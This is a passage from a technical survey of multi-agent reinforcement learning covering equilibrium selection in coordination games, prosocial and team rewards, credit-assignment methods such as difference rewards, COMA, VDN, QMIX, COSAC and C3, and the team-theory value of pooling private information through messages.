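The results with five agents depended on who interacted with whom. In a star network, four agents each played only with a central agent, and every agent had to use the same action with all its partners. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five agents played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

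Even making every agent prosocial did not solve the weak-link game. In this game, five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiplier times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Everyone does best if all choose 5, but any level that all five share is an equilibrium, because a player who raises its effort alone reduces its own reward without raising the minimum. The agents coordinated poorly even with a high multiplier.

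A rough calculation helps explain this. Suppose the multiplier is 3 and untrained agents choose all six levels equally often. If an agent raises its effort from 2 to 3, this helps only if the other four all choose 3 or more, which has a probability of 1/16. The expected benefit is 3/16, or about 0.19, for each agent.

The prosocial agents in this experiment combined their own reward with the group average. If the two parts have equal weight, each unit of effort subtracts 0.6 from an agent's reward, so the agent learns to do less. As the others also do less, high effort becomes even less useful. With a pure team reward, each unit would subtract only 0.2, still slightly more than the expected benefit of that unit. The experiment therefore tested a weaker incentive than a pure team reward, but that reward might not have led the agents to the top effort level either.

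Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in longer games:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, agents on a 5 × 5 grid could pick plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that met the stag alone lost points.
- In their version of Harvest, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the picker, while waiting for it to mature gave 2 points to both agents.
- In Escalation, agents earned a point each for every step they took together along a path. If one left the path, the other lost more points the longer they had been walking.
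- Escalation Pong had a similar structure, and the agents had to learn it from the pixels of a video game.

Prosocial rewards generally helped in these games, but making a single agent prosocial helped much more in Harvest than in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, an agent moving at random often came across mature plants. If one agent learned to wait, the other could easily learn to do the same.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, so that agent usually met it alone and learned to avoid it. A prosocial reward for both agents helped because each then had a reason to join a partner that the stag had caught. In a version where the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because random movement almost never brought them both to it at once.

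### The climbing game

The Stag Hunt is relatively easy for agents with a team reward because it has only two actions. If both agents start by choosing at random, each hunts half the time. In any symmetric Stag Hunt with a team reward, the threshold for hunting (how often the partner must hunt for hunting to be the better choice) is below 1/2, so hunting has the higher expected reward from the start.

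Separate learners can fail to reach the best joint outcome when there is a third action, as in Claus and Boutilier's climbing game. Both agents receive the reward shown for their pair of actions. Researchers still use the game as a test, including in *QSIM* (2026), a study of learning from joint rewards.

| | B chooses b0 | B chooses b1 | B chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
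| A chooses a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A chooses a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best pair is a0 and b0. But while B still chooses at random, a0 earns A an average of −6.3, compared with −7.7 for a1 and 3.7 for a2. For the same reason, b2 looks best to B. The agents usually learn as follows:

1. They settle on a2 and b2, which earn 5.
2. B occasionally tries b1 and finds that it earns 6 while A keeps choosing a2, so B switches.
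3. A then finds that a1 earns 7 against b1, and switches too.
4. Both stop there, because any agent that changes its action alone now earns less.

Both agents would have to change their actions at the same time to raise the reward from 7 to 11. If only one changes, the reward falls to −30. Simultaneous changes also become rarer as the agents explore less, but exploring less is one of the conditions for reaching an equilibrium.

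Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's actions and learned a value for every pair of actions. These agents did little better than agents that tracked only their own actions. They could learn that a0 and b0 together earn 11, but they still chose actions according to what the partner usually did.

The researchers then made these agents more optimistic by giving extra weight to the best reward each action could bring. In another game, with two equilibria worth 10 and one worth 2, agents that mixed ordinary and optimistic estimates reached an equilibrium worth 10 every time. Agents that used only optimistic estimates did badly because they could not coordinate on one of the two better equilibria.

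A mathematical analysis shows that the problem does not depend on large penalties. *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits* (Li, Lai and Wang, October 2026) studies agents that see only their own actions and a common reward, and don't know whether other agents exist. In one example, two agents each have three actions. They earn 0.9 if neither chooses the third action, 1 if both do, and nothing if only one does.

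If both agents start by choosing at random, the third action earns an average of 0.33, while each of the others earns 0.6. An agent would learn to prefer the third action only if its partner chose it more than 47% of the time. Li and colleagues proved that, if the learning steps are small enough and shrink over time, the agents give up the best action with a probability of at least one half.

The loss here is only 0.1, but more training would not remove it. The paper also gives conditions under which the same learning rule finds the best joint action. Checking these conditions requires the complete table of rewards, which the agents never see.

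### Recent work on equilibrium selection

No general method yet guarantees that separate learners will find the best equilibrium. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly improves their chances by changing how agents learn or by giving them more to coordinate with.

One approach to the problem in the climbing game is optimism, which means giving more weight to high rewards. In a grid game in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best meeting place carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed, while a worse one was safer. Ordinary learners tended to settle at the safer place, and optimistic learners were better at reaching the best one. However, optimistic learners underestimate how often the penalty will occur, so they can lose a lot of reward if a partner keeps making mistakes.

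Agents can also consider how their actions affect what others learn. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Stag Hunt without changing the agents' rewards. They started pairs of agents from a 21 × 21 grid of initial policies. Learners that anticipated their partner's updates ended up hunting together from 42.6% of the starting points, compared with 27.0% for ordinary learners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of runs that ended in cooperation rose from 8% to between 32% and 37%.

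Most runs therefore still ended in the worse outcome. The first results with neural networks were also noisier. Agents that keep trying to influence each other may settle slightly away from an equilibrium of the original game, so Shcherbinin and colleagues propose phasing out this part of the update once cooperation is established.

A shared signal can help selfish agents reach better outcomes. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the game of chicken, two drivers each get 6 if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium has a joint welfare of 9.33. If a mediator chooses a pair of actions at random and privately tells each driver what to do, joint welfare can reach 10.5, and neither driver would gain by disobeying. With a team reward, swerving would be each driver's best choice whatever the other did, so both would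 swerve and joint welfare would be 12.

Correlated equilibria, the outcomes that agents can sustain with a mediator, can also be good or bad for the group. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) therefore maximizes joint welfare while limiting how much each agent could gain by deviating, so it can't reach high joint welfare by leaving one agent with a strong reason to deviate.

Another approach lets agents act in sequence. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that policies can reach the global optimum if each agent sees the actions of all the agents before it. In the climbing game, B would see A's choice and could learn the best reply to each. A would then find that a0 leads to 11, a1 to 7 and a2 to 6, and would choose a0. This solves the coordination problem, but the two agents no longer act independently because B's action depends on A's.

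*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) avoids the choice between equilibria by replacing the Nash equilibrium with a risk-averse alternative that has only one solution at each step. In a cooking game where agents had to complete a chain of tasks to deliver soup, those that computed a Nash equilibrium at every step could switch between equilibria partway through. Moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as Nash-based partners. A single solution makes behaviour consistent, but that solution may not have the highest joint welfare.

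Even agents that have found an optimum may fail with new partners. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 for choosing the same symbol. One pair learns always to choose 0, and another learns always to choose 1. Both pairs score perfectly, but an agent from one pair matched with an agent from the other earns nothing. For this reason, Garrido-Merchán recommends testing agents from separate training runs together.

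### A lone prosocial agent

In a Stag Hunt, an agent can benefit from being prosocial even if its partner is selfish, because both do better when they hunt the stag together. In a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, however, the selfish partner may take advantage of the prosocial agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer warned.

Suppose A has a prosocial weight of 1/2 and B is selfish. B defects, and A keeps cooperating because its reward also counts B's points. Compared with mutual defection, joint welfare rises from 2 to 5, but all the gain goes to B, and A's score falls from 1 to 0.

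A smaller prosocial weight does not necessarily protect A. Any weight above 0.2 makes A cooperate with a defector, but only a weight above 0.4 makes it cooperate with a cooperator. If both agents have a weight of 0.3, one cooperates and the other defects in every stable outcome. The total is then 5 instead of 6, and the cooperator gets nothing.

A prosocial agent can also lose points in some Stag Hunts if its partner does not learn. In one version, a lone hunter gets 0 points and the forager gets 3. A prosocial agent with a weight of 1/2 then receives a reward of 1.5 for hunting alone and 1 for joining its partner in foraging, so it keeps hunting. If the partner keeps foraging, the agent itself gets 0 points in every round instead of 1.

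Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest conditional cooperation for social dilemmas, in which an agent cooperates only as long as its partner does. A selfish partner may also exploit a prosocial agent in the item-division game. An agent with a team reward prefers any deal with a positive total to no deal, so the partner may learn to demand nearly everything and wait. The prosocial agent can propose a better division, but it cannot credibly threaten to let the time run out.

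## Assigning credit under a shared reward

A team reward is highest when the team does best, but an agent cannot easily tell from it which of its own actions helped. This credit assignment problem can slow learning or make it fail, even in a game with no bad equilibria.

### Noise from teammates

Suppose each of n agents earns a reward that varies independently of the others' with variance σ². The team reward is the sum of these rewards, so its variance is nσ². If an agent estimates an action's value by averaging the team reward over m trials, the variance of its estimate is nσ²/m. It therefore needs n times as many trials to reach a given precision as it would if only its own reward varied.

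For example, suppose each agent's reward has a standard deviation of 5 points, and an agent must estimate an action's average reward with a standard error of 0.5. With its own reward alone, it needs (5/0.5)² = 100 trials. If it learns from the sum of 100 agents' independent rewards, the standard deviation is 50, so it needs 10,000 trials. Using the team's average instead of the sum doesn't help, because this shrinks the effect of the agent's action as much as the noise. If the agents' rewards tend to rise and fall together, the agent needs even more trials.

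Some of this noise comes from teammates trying different actions as they learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that this may slow learning from prosocial rewards when an agent only weakly influences others' results. Raising the prosocial weight can thus improve an agent's incentives while making them harder to learn from.

### Idle agents

Under a shared reward, an agent also receives reward for its teammates' work. Suppose one agent can solve a task 90% of the time alone, and a second agent's help would raise this to 95%. The second agent receives the full reward 90% of the time even if it does nothing, and a simple method such as REINFORCE makes idling more probable each time the agent idles and the task is solved. Helping yields a slightly higher average reward, but the agent needs about 220 trials each of helping and idling before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

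*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in pairs of language models. A Thinker wrote out its reasoning, and a Solver used it to answer a mathematics question. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone. A shared reward would still reinforce the Thinker's message whenever the Solver answered correctly, even if the message had made a correct answer less likely.

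Agents can also become idle because their first attempts to contribute lower the shared reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a football team in which one player has become the better scorer. The team does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Sunehag and colleagues found this kind of "lazy agent" when a single central learner controlled both agents.

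### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the joint reward minus what it would have been without the agent's action. If G is the joint reward, a is the list of all agents' actions and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing, then

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ).

The second term does not depend on what agent i actually did, so if agent i switches from x to y while the other agents' actions stay the same, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. The difference reward therefore ranks an agent's own actions in the same order as joint welfare does, whatever the default action is.

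Suppose agents A, B and C can each open one of three boxes. The red box holds 10 points, the blue box 6 and the green box 4, and the team earns the contents of each opened box once, however many agents open it. A opens the red box and C opens the blue box. The table shows B's options.

| B's action | Team reward | Team reward without B | B's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 0 |
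| Red | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Blue | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Green | 20 | 16 | 4 |

B receives a team reward of 16 even if it does nothing, but it receives a difference reward only if it opens the green box. The difference reward also removes noise. If the contents of the blue box varied from round to round, B's team reward would vary too, but its difference reward for choosing green would always be 4.

Difference rewards need not add up to the team reward. If A and B both open red, the team earns 10 points, but each agent's difference reward is 0 because the other would have opened the box anyway. Difference rewards also have the same equilibria as the team reward, since any change an agent makes alone has the same effect on both rewards, so two agents stuck at 7 points in the climbing game would still be stuck.

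### Alignment and sensitivity

The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two researchers at NASA who wanted to control large systems, such as computer networks, with many separate learners. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, set out two criteria for an agent's reward:

- Alignment: an action that raises the agent's reward, given what the others do, must also raise the joint reward. Wolpert and Tumer call such a reward "factored".
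- Sensitivity: the reward should respond strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to everyone else's. They measure this by comparing how much the reward changes when the others' actions change with how much it changes when the agent's own action does.

A team reward is perfectly aligned with the team's goal, but it becomes less sensitive to each agent's own actions as the team grows. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees of a large one can hardly see their own effect on the share price. A selfish reward is often sensitive to the agent's own actions but may not be aligned with the team's goal.

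*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that, in general, no reward can meet both criteria perfectly. A perfectly sensitive reward would depend only on the agent's own action. But whether B should open the red box depends on whether A is opening it, so a reward that ignored A could not always rank B's options correctly.

All difference rewards are aligned, so a designer can look for the most sensitive one. Under some approximations, the best choice is to subtract the average joint reward over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. However, those probabilities change as the agent learns, so the reward changes too. Wolpert and Tumer therefore often used a fixed default action close to the agent's average behaviour.

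*Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* tested several rewards on 60 agents choosing which nights of the week to go to a bar. A night with x visitors added x × e^(−x/c) to the joint reward, so very quiet and very crowded nights were both worth little. When each agent went out once a week, c was 3. The highest possible total was then about 6.6, with three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. An even spread would have earned about 3.4.

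The team reward was perfectly aligned but did poorly in all six versions of the problem, while a difference reward based on the average action did well in all of them. Another difference reward, which compared each agent's choice with going every night, did badly when agents went out only a few times a week, so the choice of default mattered.

### Counterfactual baselines

Computing a difference reward directly takes an extra simulation for each agent, and a sensible default action may be hard to find. In 2017, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA that learns to predict the missing results. It works as follows:

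1. During training, a central network called the critic sees the state of the game and every agent's action, and learns to predict the team's future reward.
2. For each agent, the critic keeps the teammates' current actions fixed and predicts the team's reward for every action that the agent could have taken.
3. The method averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
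4. It subtracts the baseline from the prediction for the action actually taken. If the result is positive, the action becomes more probable.

In the box example, suppose B is equally likely to open each box. The predictions are 16, 16 and 20, so the baseline is about 17.3. Opening green gets a credit of 2.7, and opening red or blue gets −1.3.

The baseline has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's most sensitive reward, but the changing probabilities no longer cause a problem. The baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took, so it reduces the noise in the policy update without changing the update's average. The critic is also fairly compact, because it takes the teammates' actions as an input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs instead of 100,000.

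Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see only part of the map. On average, COMA did significantly better than other methods that trained policies with a critic. But the credit it assigns is only as accurate as the critic's predictions about actions the agents did not take.

### Value factorisation

Another approach splits the predicted team reward into a part for each agent. In the value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, each agent has a network that assigns a value to each of its actions, based only on its own observations. Training adds up the values of the agents' chosen actions and adjusts all the networks so that the sum predicts the team's future reward. After training, each agent picks its highest-valued action, and these separate choices also maximize the sum because each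 agent's value is added independently.

VDN did much better than independent learners and a central controller in a set of two-player maze games. But a sum cannot represent cases where the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. In the climbing game, if both agents choose at random, the sum that best fits the rewards gives the highest values to a2 and b2, not to the best pair, a0 and b0.

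In 2018, Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced QMIX, a more flexible version. It replaces the sum with a network that can combine the agents' values in many ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore still choose its best action separately, but its ranking of actions can't depend on what a teammate is choosing at the same moment. The climbing game doesn't meet this condition, because A's best action is a0 if B chooses b0 and a1 if B chooses b1.

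COMA, VDN and QMIX use information from the whole team during training, but the agents act separately afterwards. The methods therefore differ from both independent learning and a plain team reward.

### Evidence that a shared reward can be enough

Later work on StarCraft cast doubt on the need for these methods. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which PPO agents trained only on the team reward matched agents trained with credit-assignment methods. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change a policy.

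One reason may be that all the agents shared the same network, so each game provided n sets of experience for the same policy. If the agents are in similar situations, this can roughly cancel the factor of n in the earlier variance calculation. Sharing a network helps less when the agents have very different roles.

The same dispute has come up again with language models. The developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that coordinates the others, because they considered credit among several agents too ambiguous and training too unstable. Zarov and colleagues instead trained whole teams of up to nine agents, all sharing one set of weights, on one collective reward, and the teams improved. This suggests that a team can learn without per-agent credit, but they did not test whether such credit would have made learning faster. They also needed large batches and say it is unclear whether the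 method would work for hundreds of agents.

The clearest evidence on team size comes from *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). Its method, for agents that act in a fixed order, fits a simple model of how each agent's action affects the team reward. It then uses the model to estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently and the later agents had responded, which takes no extra reward measurements. The paper compares this method with shared credit and with C3, which replaces an agent's action and runs the rest of the team again. Every method had the same number of reward measurements. The table shows how far the agents fell short of the best possible reward during training, so lower is better.

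| Number of agents | Shared credit | COSAC | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

In simple artificial games, shared credit was best for two agents, and COSAC had a clear lead only in larger teams. The results with language models were less clear. On a coding task with four agents, COSAC cut the shortfall during training by 61% compared with shared credit, but a single problem accounted for 81% of the gain. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs.

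C3 did much better in its developers' own tests. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it to train a pair of language models on mathematics problems, with one writing a plan and the other the solution. On a standard test, the pair scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a pair trained with shared credit. Both methods used eight runs per problem. C3 split its eight into two plans with four solutions each, so it needed no extra reward measurements. In Deshmukh and colleagues' tests, the extra measurements used up much of the budget and left room for fewer policy updates.

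Results for credit based on removing an agent are more mixed. Li and colleagues found that, in four models trained with one method, this form of credit raised scores on the same mathematics test by 1 to 2.2 points over a shared reward. But on another test, one model's score fell from 57.5% to 45%. These comparisons also did not give the two reward schemes equal computation. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several alternatives, including using a language model as the critic or asking one to write the function that assigns credit.

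Per-agent credit looks more like a way to save training data than a requirement. The case for it is strongest in large teams whose agents have different roles and do not share weights. Under the earlier assumptions, a shared reward only doubles the variance in a two-agent negotiation, so noise from the partner is unlikely to be the main obstacle to learning.

### Why messages are hard to credit

A message affects the reward only through what the listener does with it. In an earlier draw of the item-division game, A valued every item at 6 and B valued every item at 10. Suppose B sends a symbol, A takes it to mean that B's values are high, and A hands over all ten items. The pair earns 100 points instead of 60.

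If we calculated B's difference reward while keeping A's decision fixed, the message would get no credit, because the deal would still be worth 100 points. We have to let A decide again without the message. If A would have kept everything, the message gets a credit of 40. But if A has not yet learned to use the symbol, the pair earns 60 with or without it and the credit is 0. The credit for the same message can therefore change during training as A learns to use it.

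Deshmukh and colleagues separate an action's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the team reward, from its indirect effect, which comes from changes in what later agents do. Cheap talk has only an indirect effect. When the researchers left indirect effects out of COSAC, agents learned just as well in games where later agents mostly ignored earlier actions, but worse in games where later agents relied heavily on them.

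Value factorisation is also poorly suited to messages. The right symbol to send depends on how the listener interprets each one, so a fixed value for sending a symbol cannot be correct under every interpretation.

Language-model teams have one advantage in assigning credit, because a program can often record everything the agents read. C3 uses this record to go back to the point where an agent sent a message, replace that message and let the rest of the team continue. It repeats this several times and compares the average reward for each message with the average for the alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no other method in its collection that gave counterfactual credit to individual messages.

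Chen and colleagues checked the credit against a more precise estimate based on 16 new continuations of each message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with that estimate, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two of the more precise estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. The comparison is valid only if restoring the text restores the whole situation, which it doesn't if an agent has a hidden memory or has changed something outside the conversation.

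They also argue against measuring a message's value by deleting it, as Li and colleagues do for the Thinker. Deleting the message gives the next agent an input it would rarely see otherwise. The result reflects the value of having the first agent at all, rather than how good this message was compared with others it could have sent.

Longer chains of agents make credit assignment harder. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of the first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative first messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Most of the drop occurred because the choice of first message had almost no effect on the final answer of the ten-agent chain.

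In a babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores the speaker's messages, so even a perfect credit assignment method would give every message zero credit. More accurate credit can strengthen a code that the listener has begun to use, but it cannot give the speaker a reason to start one, so some designers reward informative messages directly.

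## How much pooling private information is worth

Under a team reward, agents gain from messages only if the messages lead to a better outcome. The most they can gain is the value of pooling, which is the best joint welfare they could reach by sharing all their private information minus the best they could reach by sharing none. If messages carry a penalty, the net gain from communication is at most the value of pooling minus that penalty.

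### The value of information in a team

Let θ be everything the agents know between them, x their decisions and W(x, θ) the resulting joint welfare. A silent rule δ lets each agent use only its own part of θ. The value of pooling is

E[max over x of W(x, θ)] − max over δ of E[W(δ(θ), θ)],

where E is the average over all draws. In the first term, the agents see all of θ before they choose. In the second, they need a rule that works as well as possible on average.

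The idea comes from team theory, a branch of economics that Marschak began in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). A team is a simple form of organisation whose members have the same goal but different information, like agents with a team reward. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner asked which information is worth providing and who should get it. Groves and Radner, in *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972), measured the value of a pattern of communication by subtraction, as in the formula above. They compared each manager in their model to a computer programmed by an engineer, and set aside whether real managers would report honestly.

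Pooling information can't hurt a team that makes the best use of what it knows. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves this for games with many steps. If team members share everything, each can work out what the others would have sent under any other policy, even one that involved silence or lying, and act as it would have acted then. Full sharing can therefore always match the other policy's result. The proof assumes that messages are free, instant and noiseless, as Amato's version does, and also that agents remember everything. It applies only to the best possible policies, so learning agents may still do worse when they have to learn to use an extra channel.

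### One unit of one item

In the item-division game, points add across items, so we can work out the value of pooling for a single unit. Let a be A's value for the unit and b be B's. Each is independently and equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. (The real game excludes agents that value all three types at 0, but this rules out only one draw in 1,331 for each agent.) Suppose that A decides who gets the unit and B accepts.

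1. **A always keeps the unit.** The pair earns the average of A's eleven possible values, 55/11 = 5.00.
2. **A keeps the unit unless it is worth nothing to A.** The ten values from 1 to 10 add up to 55. When a = 0, B gets the unit and earns 5 on average. The result is (55 + 5)/11 = 5.45.
3. **A keeps the unit only if a is above 5.** This is the best silent rule, because giving the unit away earns 5 on average. The values from 6 to 10 add up to 40, and the six values from 0 to 5 each lead to an average of 5. The result is (40 + 30)/11 = 6.36.
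4. **B first reports whether b is at most 5 or above 5.** This takes one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer.
   - After a low report (probability 6/11), b averages 2.5, so A keeps the unit if a is 3 or more. The pair earns (52 + 3 × 2.5)/11 = 5.41.
   - After a high report (probability 5/11), b averages 8, so A keeps the unit only if a is 9 or 10. The pair earns (19 + 9 × 8)/11 = 8.27.
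   - Overall, the pair earns 6/11 × 5.41 + 5/11 × 8.27 = 6.71.
5. **B reports b exactly.** The unit goes to whoever values it more. Of the 121 equally likely pairs of values, 2k + 1 have k as the higher value. The average is the sum of k(2k + 1) for k from 0 to 10, divided by 121, which is 825/121 = 6.82.

| Rule | Points per unit | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps everything | 5.00 | 73% |
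| A keeps anything it values above 0 | 5.45 | 80% |
| A keeps items it values above 5 | 6.36 | 93% |
| One-bit report from B | 6.71 | 98% |
| Full pooling | 6.82 | 100% |

The second rule is the shortcut from the footnote in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. The third is just as silent and does much better.

The value of pooling is therefore 6.82 − 6.36 = 0.45 points per unit. A pool holds 7.5 units on average, so perfect communication would add about 3.4 points to a draw in which the optimum averages 51. The benefit would look four times as large if it were measured against the rule of giving everything to one agent, so an experiment needs a good comparison without communication. The prosocial agents trained with every channel closed averaged 95% of the optimum.

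### Why silence costs so little

The silent rule gives the unit to the wrong agent in only 25 of the 121 cases. These mistakes lose 2.2 points on average, because A tends to make them when the two values are close. If A values the unit at 9, for example, keeping it is wrong only when B values it at 10, and the mistake loses one point. The largest possible loss is 5 points, when A gives away a unit that it values at 5 and B values at 0.

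One agent's report is enough to remove all these errors. Once A knows b, it can compare the two values, and B only has to accept the result. If both agents described their values in full, half of the information would be redundant. Cao and colleagues concluded that their prosocial agents had settled on one speaking and the other listening.

The report can also be coarse. The table shows the best result for each number of bits B can send about a unit.

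| Bits | Groups of values B can distinguish | Points per unit | Gain from the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.36 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 6.71 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.79 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.82 | 0.02 |

The first bit captures 76% of the value of pooling. Although b has eleven possible values, reporting only which of six groups it falls in (0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 or 10) captures all of it, because A still never makes a mistake. After the report "4–5", for example, A keeps the unit if A values it at 5 or more and gives it away otherwise, which is right whether b is 4 or 5.

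Agents could send such reports without a symbol channel. When a pool holds five units of a type, a visible proposal can ask for any number from 0 to 5, giving six possible signals. B could open with a proposal that encodes its values, A could reply with the best division, and B could accept, all within the minimum of four turns. Types with fewer units allow fewer signals, but averaged over all pools, this scheme would still earn 99.7% of the optimum. The agents would still have to learn a shared convention, because A would need to read B's opening proposal as a code instead of accepting it.

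### A game in which silence is costly

Suppose a lock has eleven settings. B can see which one is correct, but A has to choose. The pair earns 10 points if A is right and nothing otherwise. Without a message, A has a 1/11 chance of guessing correctly, so the pair earns an average of 10/11, or about 0.91 points. A one-bit report that divides the settings into two groups doubles A's chance to 2/11, because A can pick one setting from the reported group. If B reports the exact setting, the pair earns all 10 points.

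| | Item division | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6.36 (93%) | 0.91 (9%) |
| One-bit report | 6.71 (98%) | 1.82 (18%) |
| Full pooling | 6.82 | 10.00 |
| Value of pooling | 0.45 | 9.09 |

B's private information has eleven equally likely possibilities in both games, but pooling it is worth 20 times as much in the lock game. A near miss earns nothing there, so coarse reports are of little use, and each additional setting that B can distinguish adds the same 0.91 points. The same team reward would give two agents a strong incentive to develop a detailed code for the lock but a weak one for dividing items. Designers of hidden-profile tasks, now a common test for teams of language models, deliberately give each member facts that point to a wrong answer, so that a team does badly if its members don't share what they know.

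Agents in the item-division game also lose more reward by staying silent when there are more of them. If A has to choose among four agents, including itself, the best silent rule still earns 6.36, because A has no information about which of the others values the unit most. The highest of four values averages 8.27, so the silent rule earns 77% of the optimum. With ten agents, it earns 68%.

### Short messages in large teams

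Team theorists found other settings in which a short message is as good as a full report. In Groves and Radner's model, a resource manager divides a scarce resource among n enterprises. Each enterprise's manager observes two random facts about its own production and also makes a local decision, such as which technique to use. They compared four patterns of communication:

- The managers do not communicate.
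- The resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would demand at that price.
- Each enterprise sends the resource manager both of its facts and learns the total supply.
- Every manager learns everything.

The second and third patterns produced exactly the same expected output. An enterprise's demand is a single number, but it combines the two facts in the way needed to divide the resource. The fourth pattern had a higher expected output, but its relative advantage over the second approaches zero as the number of enterprises grows. In a large team, random differences between enterprises largely cancel out, so each manager can predict its share quite well from its own facts and the total supply.

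These exact results depend on a quadratic formula for output and on independent random facts. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) reaches a similar conclusion under more general conditions. If the resource manager has full information and the team is large, letting the other managers share everything adds almost nothing to the average output per process. In both models, the resource manager's information remains valuable even though further exchange among the other managers loses its value.

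### When messages have a cost

When sending a message carries a penalty, an agent should send one only if the expected improvement is larger than the penalty. In Pynadath and Tambe's main example, two helicopters fly across enemy territory. The escort can destroy a hidden radar unit, after which the transport can safely climb and fly twice as fast. The transport may notice that the radar is gone, or the escort can tell it and incur the penalty.

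Pynadath and Tambe varied the message's cost and how easily the transport could see the radar's destruction. They compared several rules with one that exactly weighed the costs and benefits of a single report. Relative to that rule, always reporting lost an average of 0.161 points and never reporting lost 0.160. STEAM, an existing system for coordinating teams, sends a message if the probability of a misunderstanding times its cost is more than the message's cost. It lost an average of between 0.063 and 0.083 points, depending on the cost assigned to a misunderstanding.

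A search through all possible policies found a slightly better plan. When the transport was likely to notice the destruction by itself, the escort waited one step and reported only if the transport was still flying slowly. The escort could infer what the transport knew from how far it had moved. Pynadath and Tambe hadn't programmed in this inference, but it added only 0.011 points on average.

How much a message should contain also depends on the penalty for sending it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, show that if every message carries the same penalty and the agents' observations together reveal the full situation, no language is better than exchanging those observations. If longer messages carry larger penalties, a robot may do better to send only one of its two coordinates. In the item-division game with one unit to allocate and a penalty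 of 0.05 points per bit, B should send two bits, because the second adds 0.08 points and the third would add only 0.02. With five units of the type, B should also send the third bit, because it would add about 0.12 points.

Free communication also makes good plans easier to compute. Pynadath and Tambe show that finding the best policies for a team without communication is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. With free messages, the team can plan as if it were a single agent that makes all the observations. This advantage disappears in general if sending messages reduces the team's reward, because the agents must also plan when to send them.

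People find these trade-offs difficult too. In an experiment in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, only 10% of participants recommended the best solution to a team problem. Some collected and shared too little information, while others shared so much that the improvement did not cover the cost.

### When pooling is unnecessary

Messages add nothing if every agent already sees the full situation. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the same is true if no agent observes anything, because none has information to share. Between these extremes, agents may have different information and still not need to pool it.

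Pooling private information gains a team nothing when its agents have separate tasks. Goldman and Zilberstein note that a team problem can split into independent ones if each agent's reward depends only on its own situation and actions. Each agent then maximizes its own part of the total, so the team reaches the highest possible total without any messages.

In other cases, an agent's own information is enough to make the best decision. Suppose that each agent values a unit at either 0 or 10, with equal probability. If A values it at 10, A should keep it, because nobody can value it more. If A values it at 0, A can give it away without lowering the total. The silent rule earns 7.5 points on average, the same as with full pooling.

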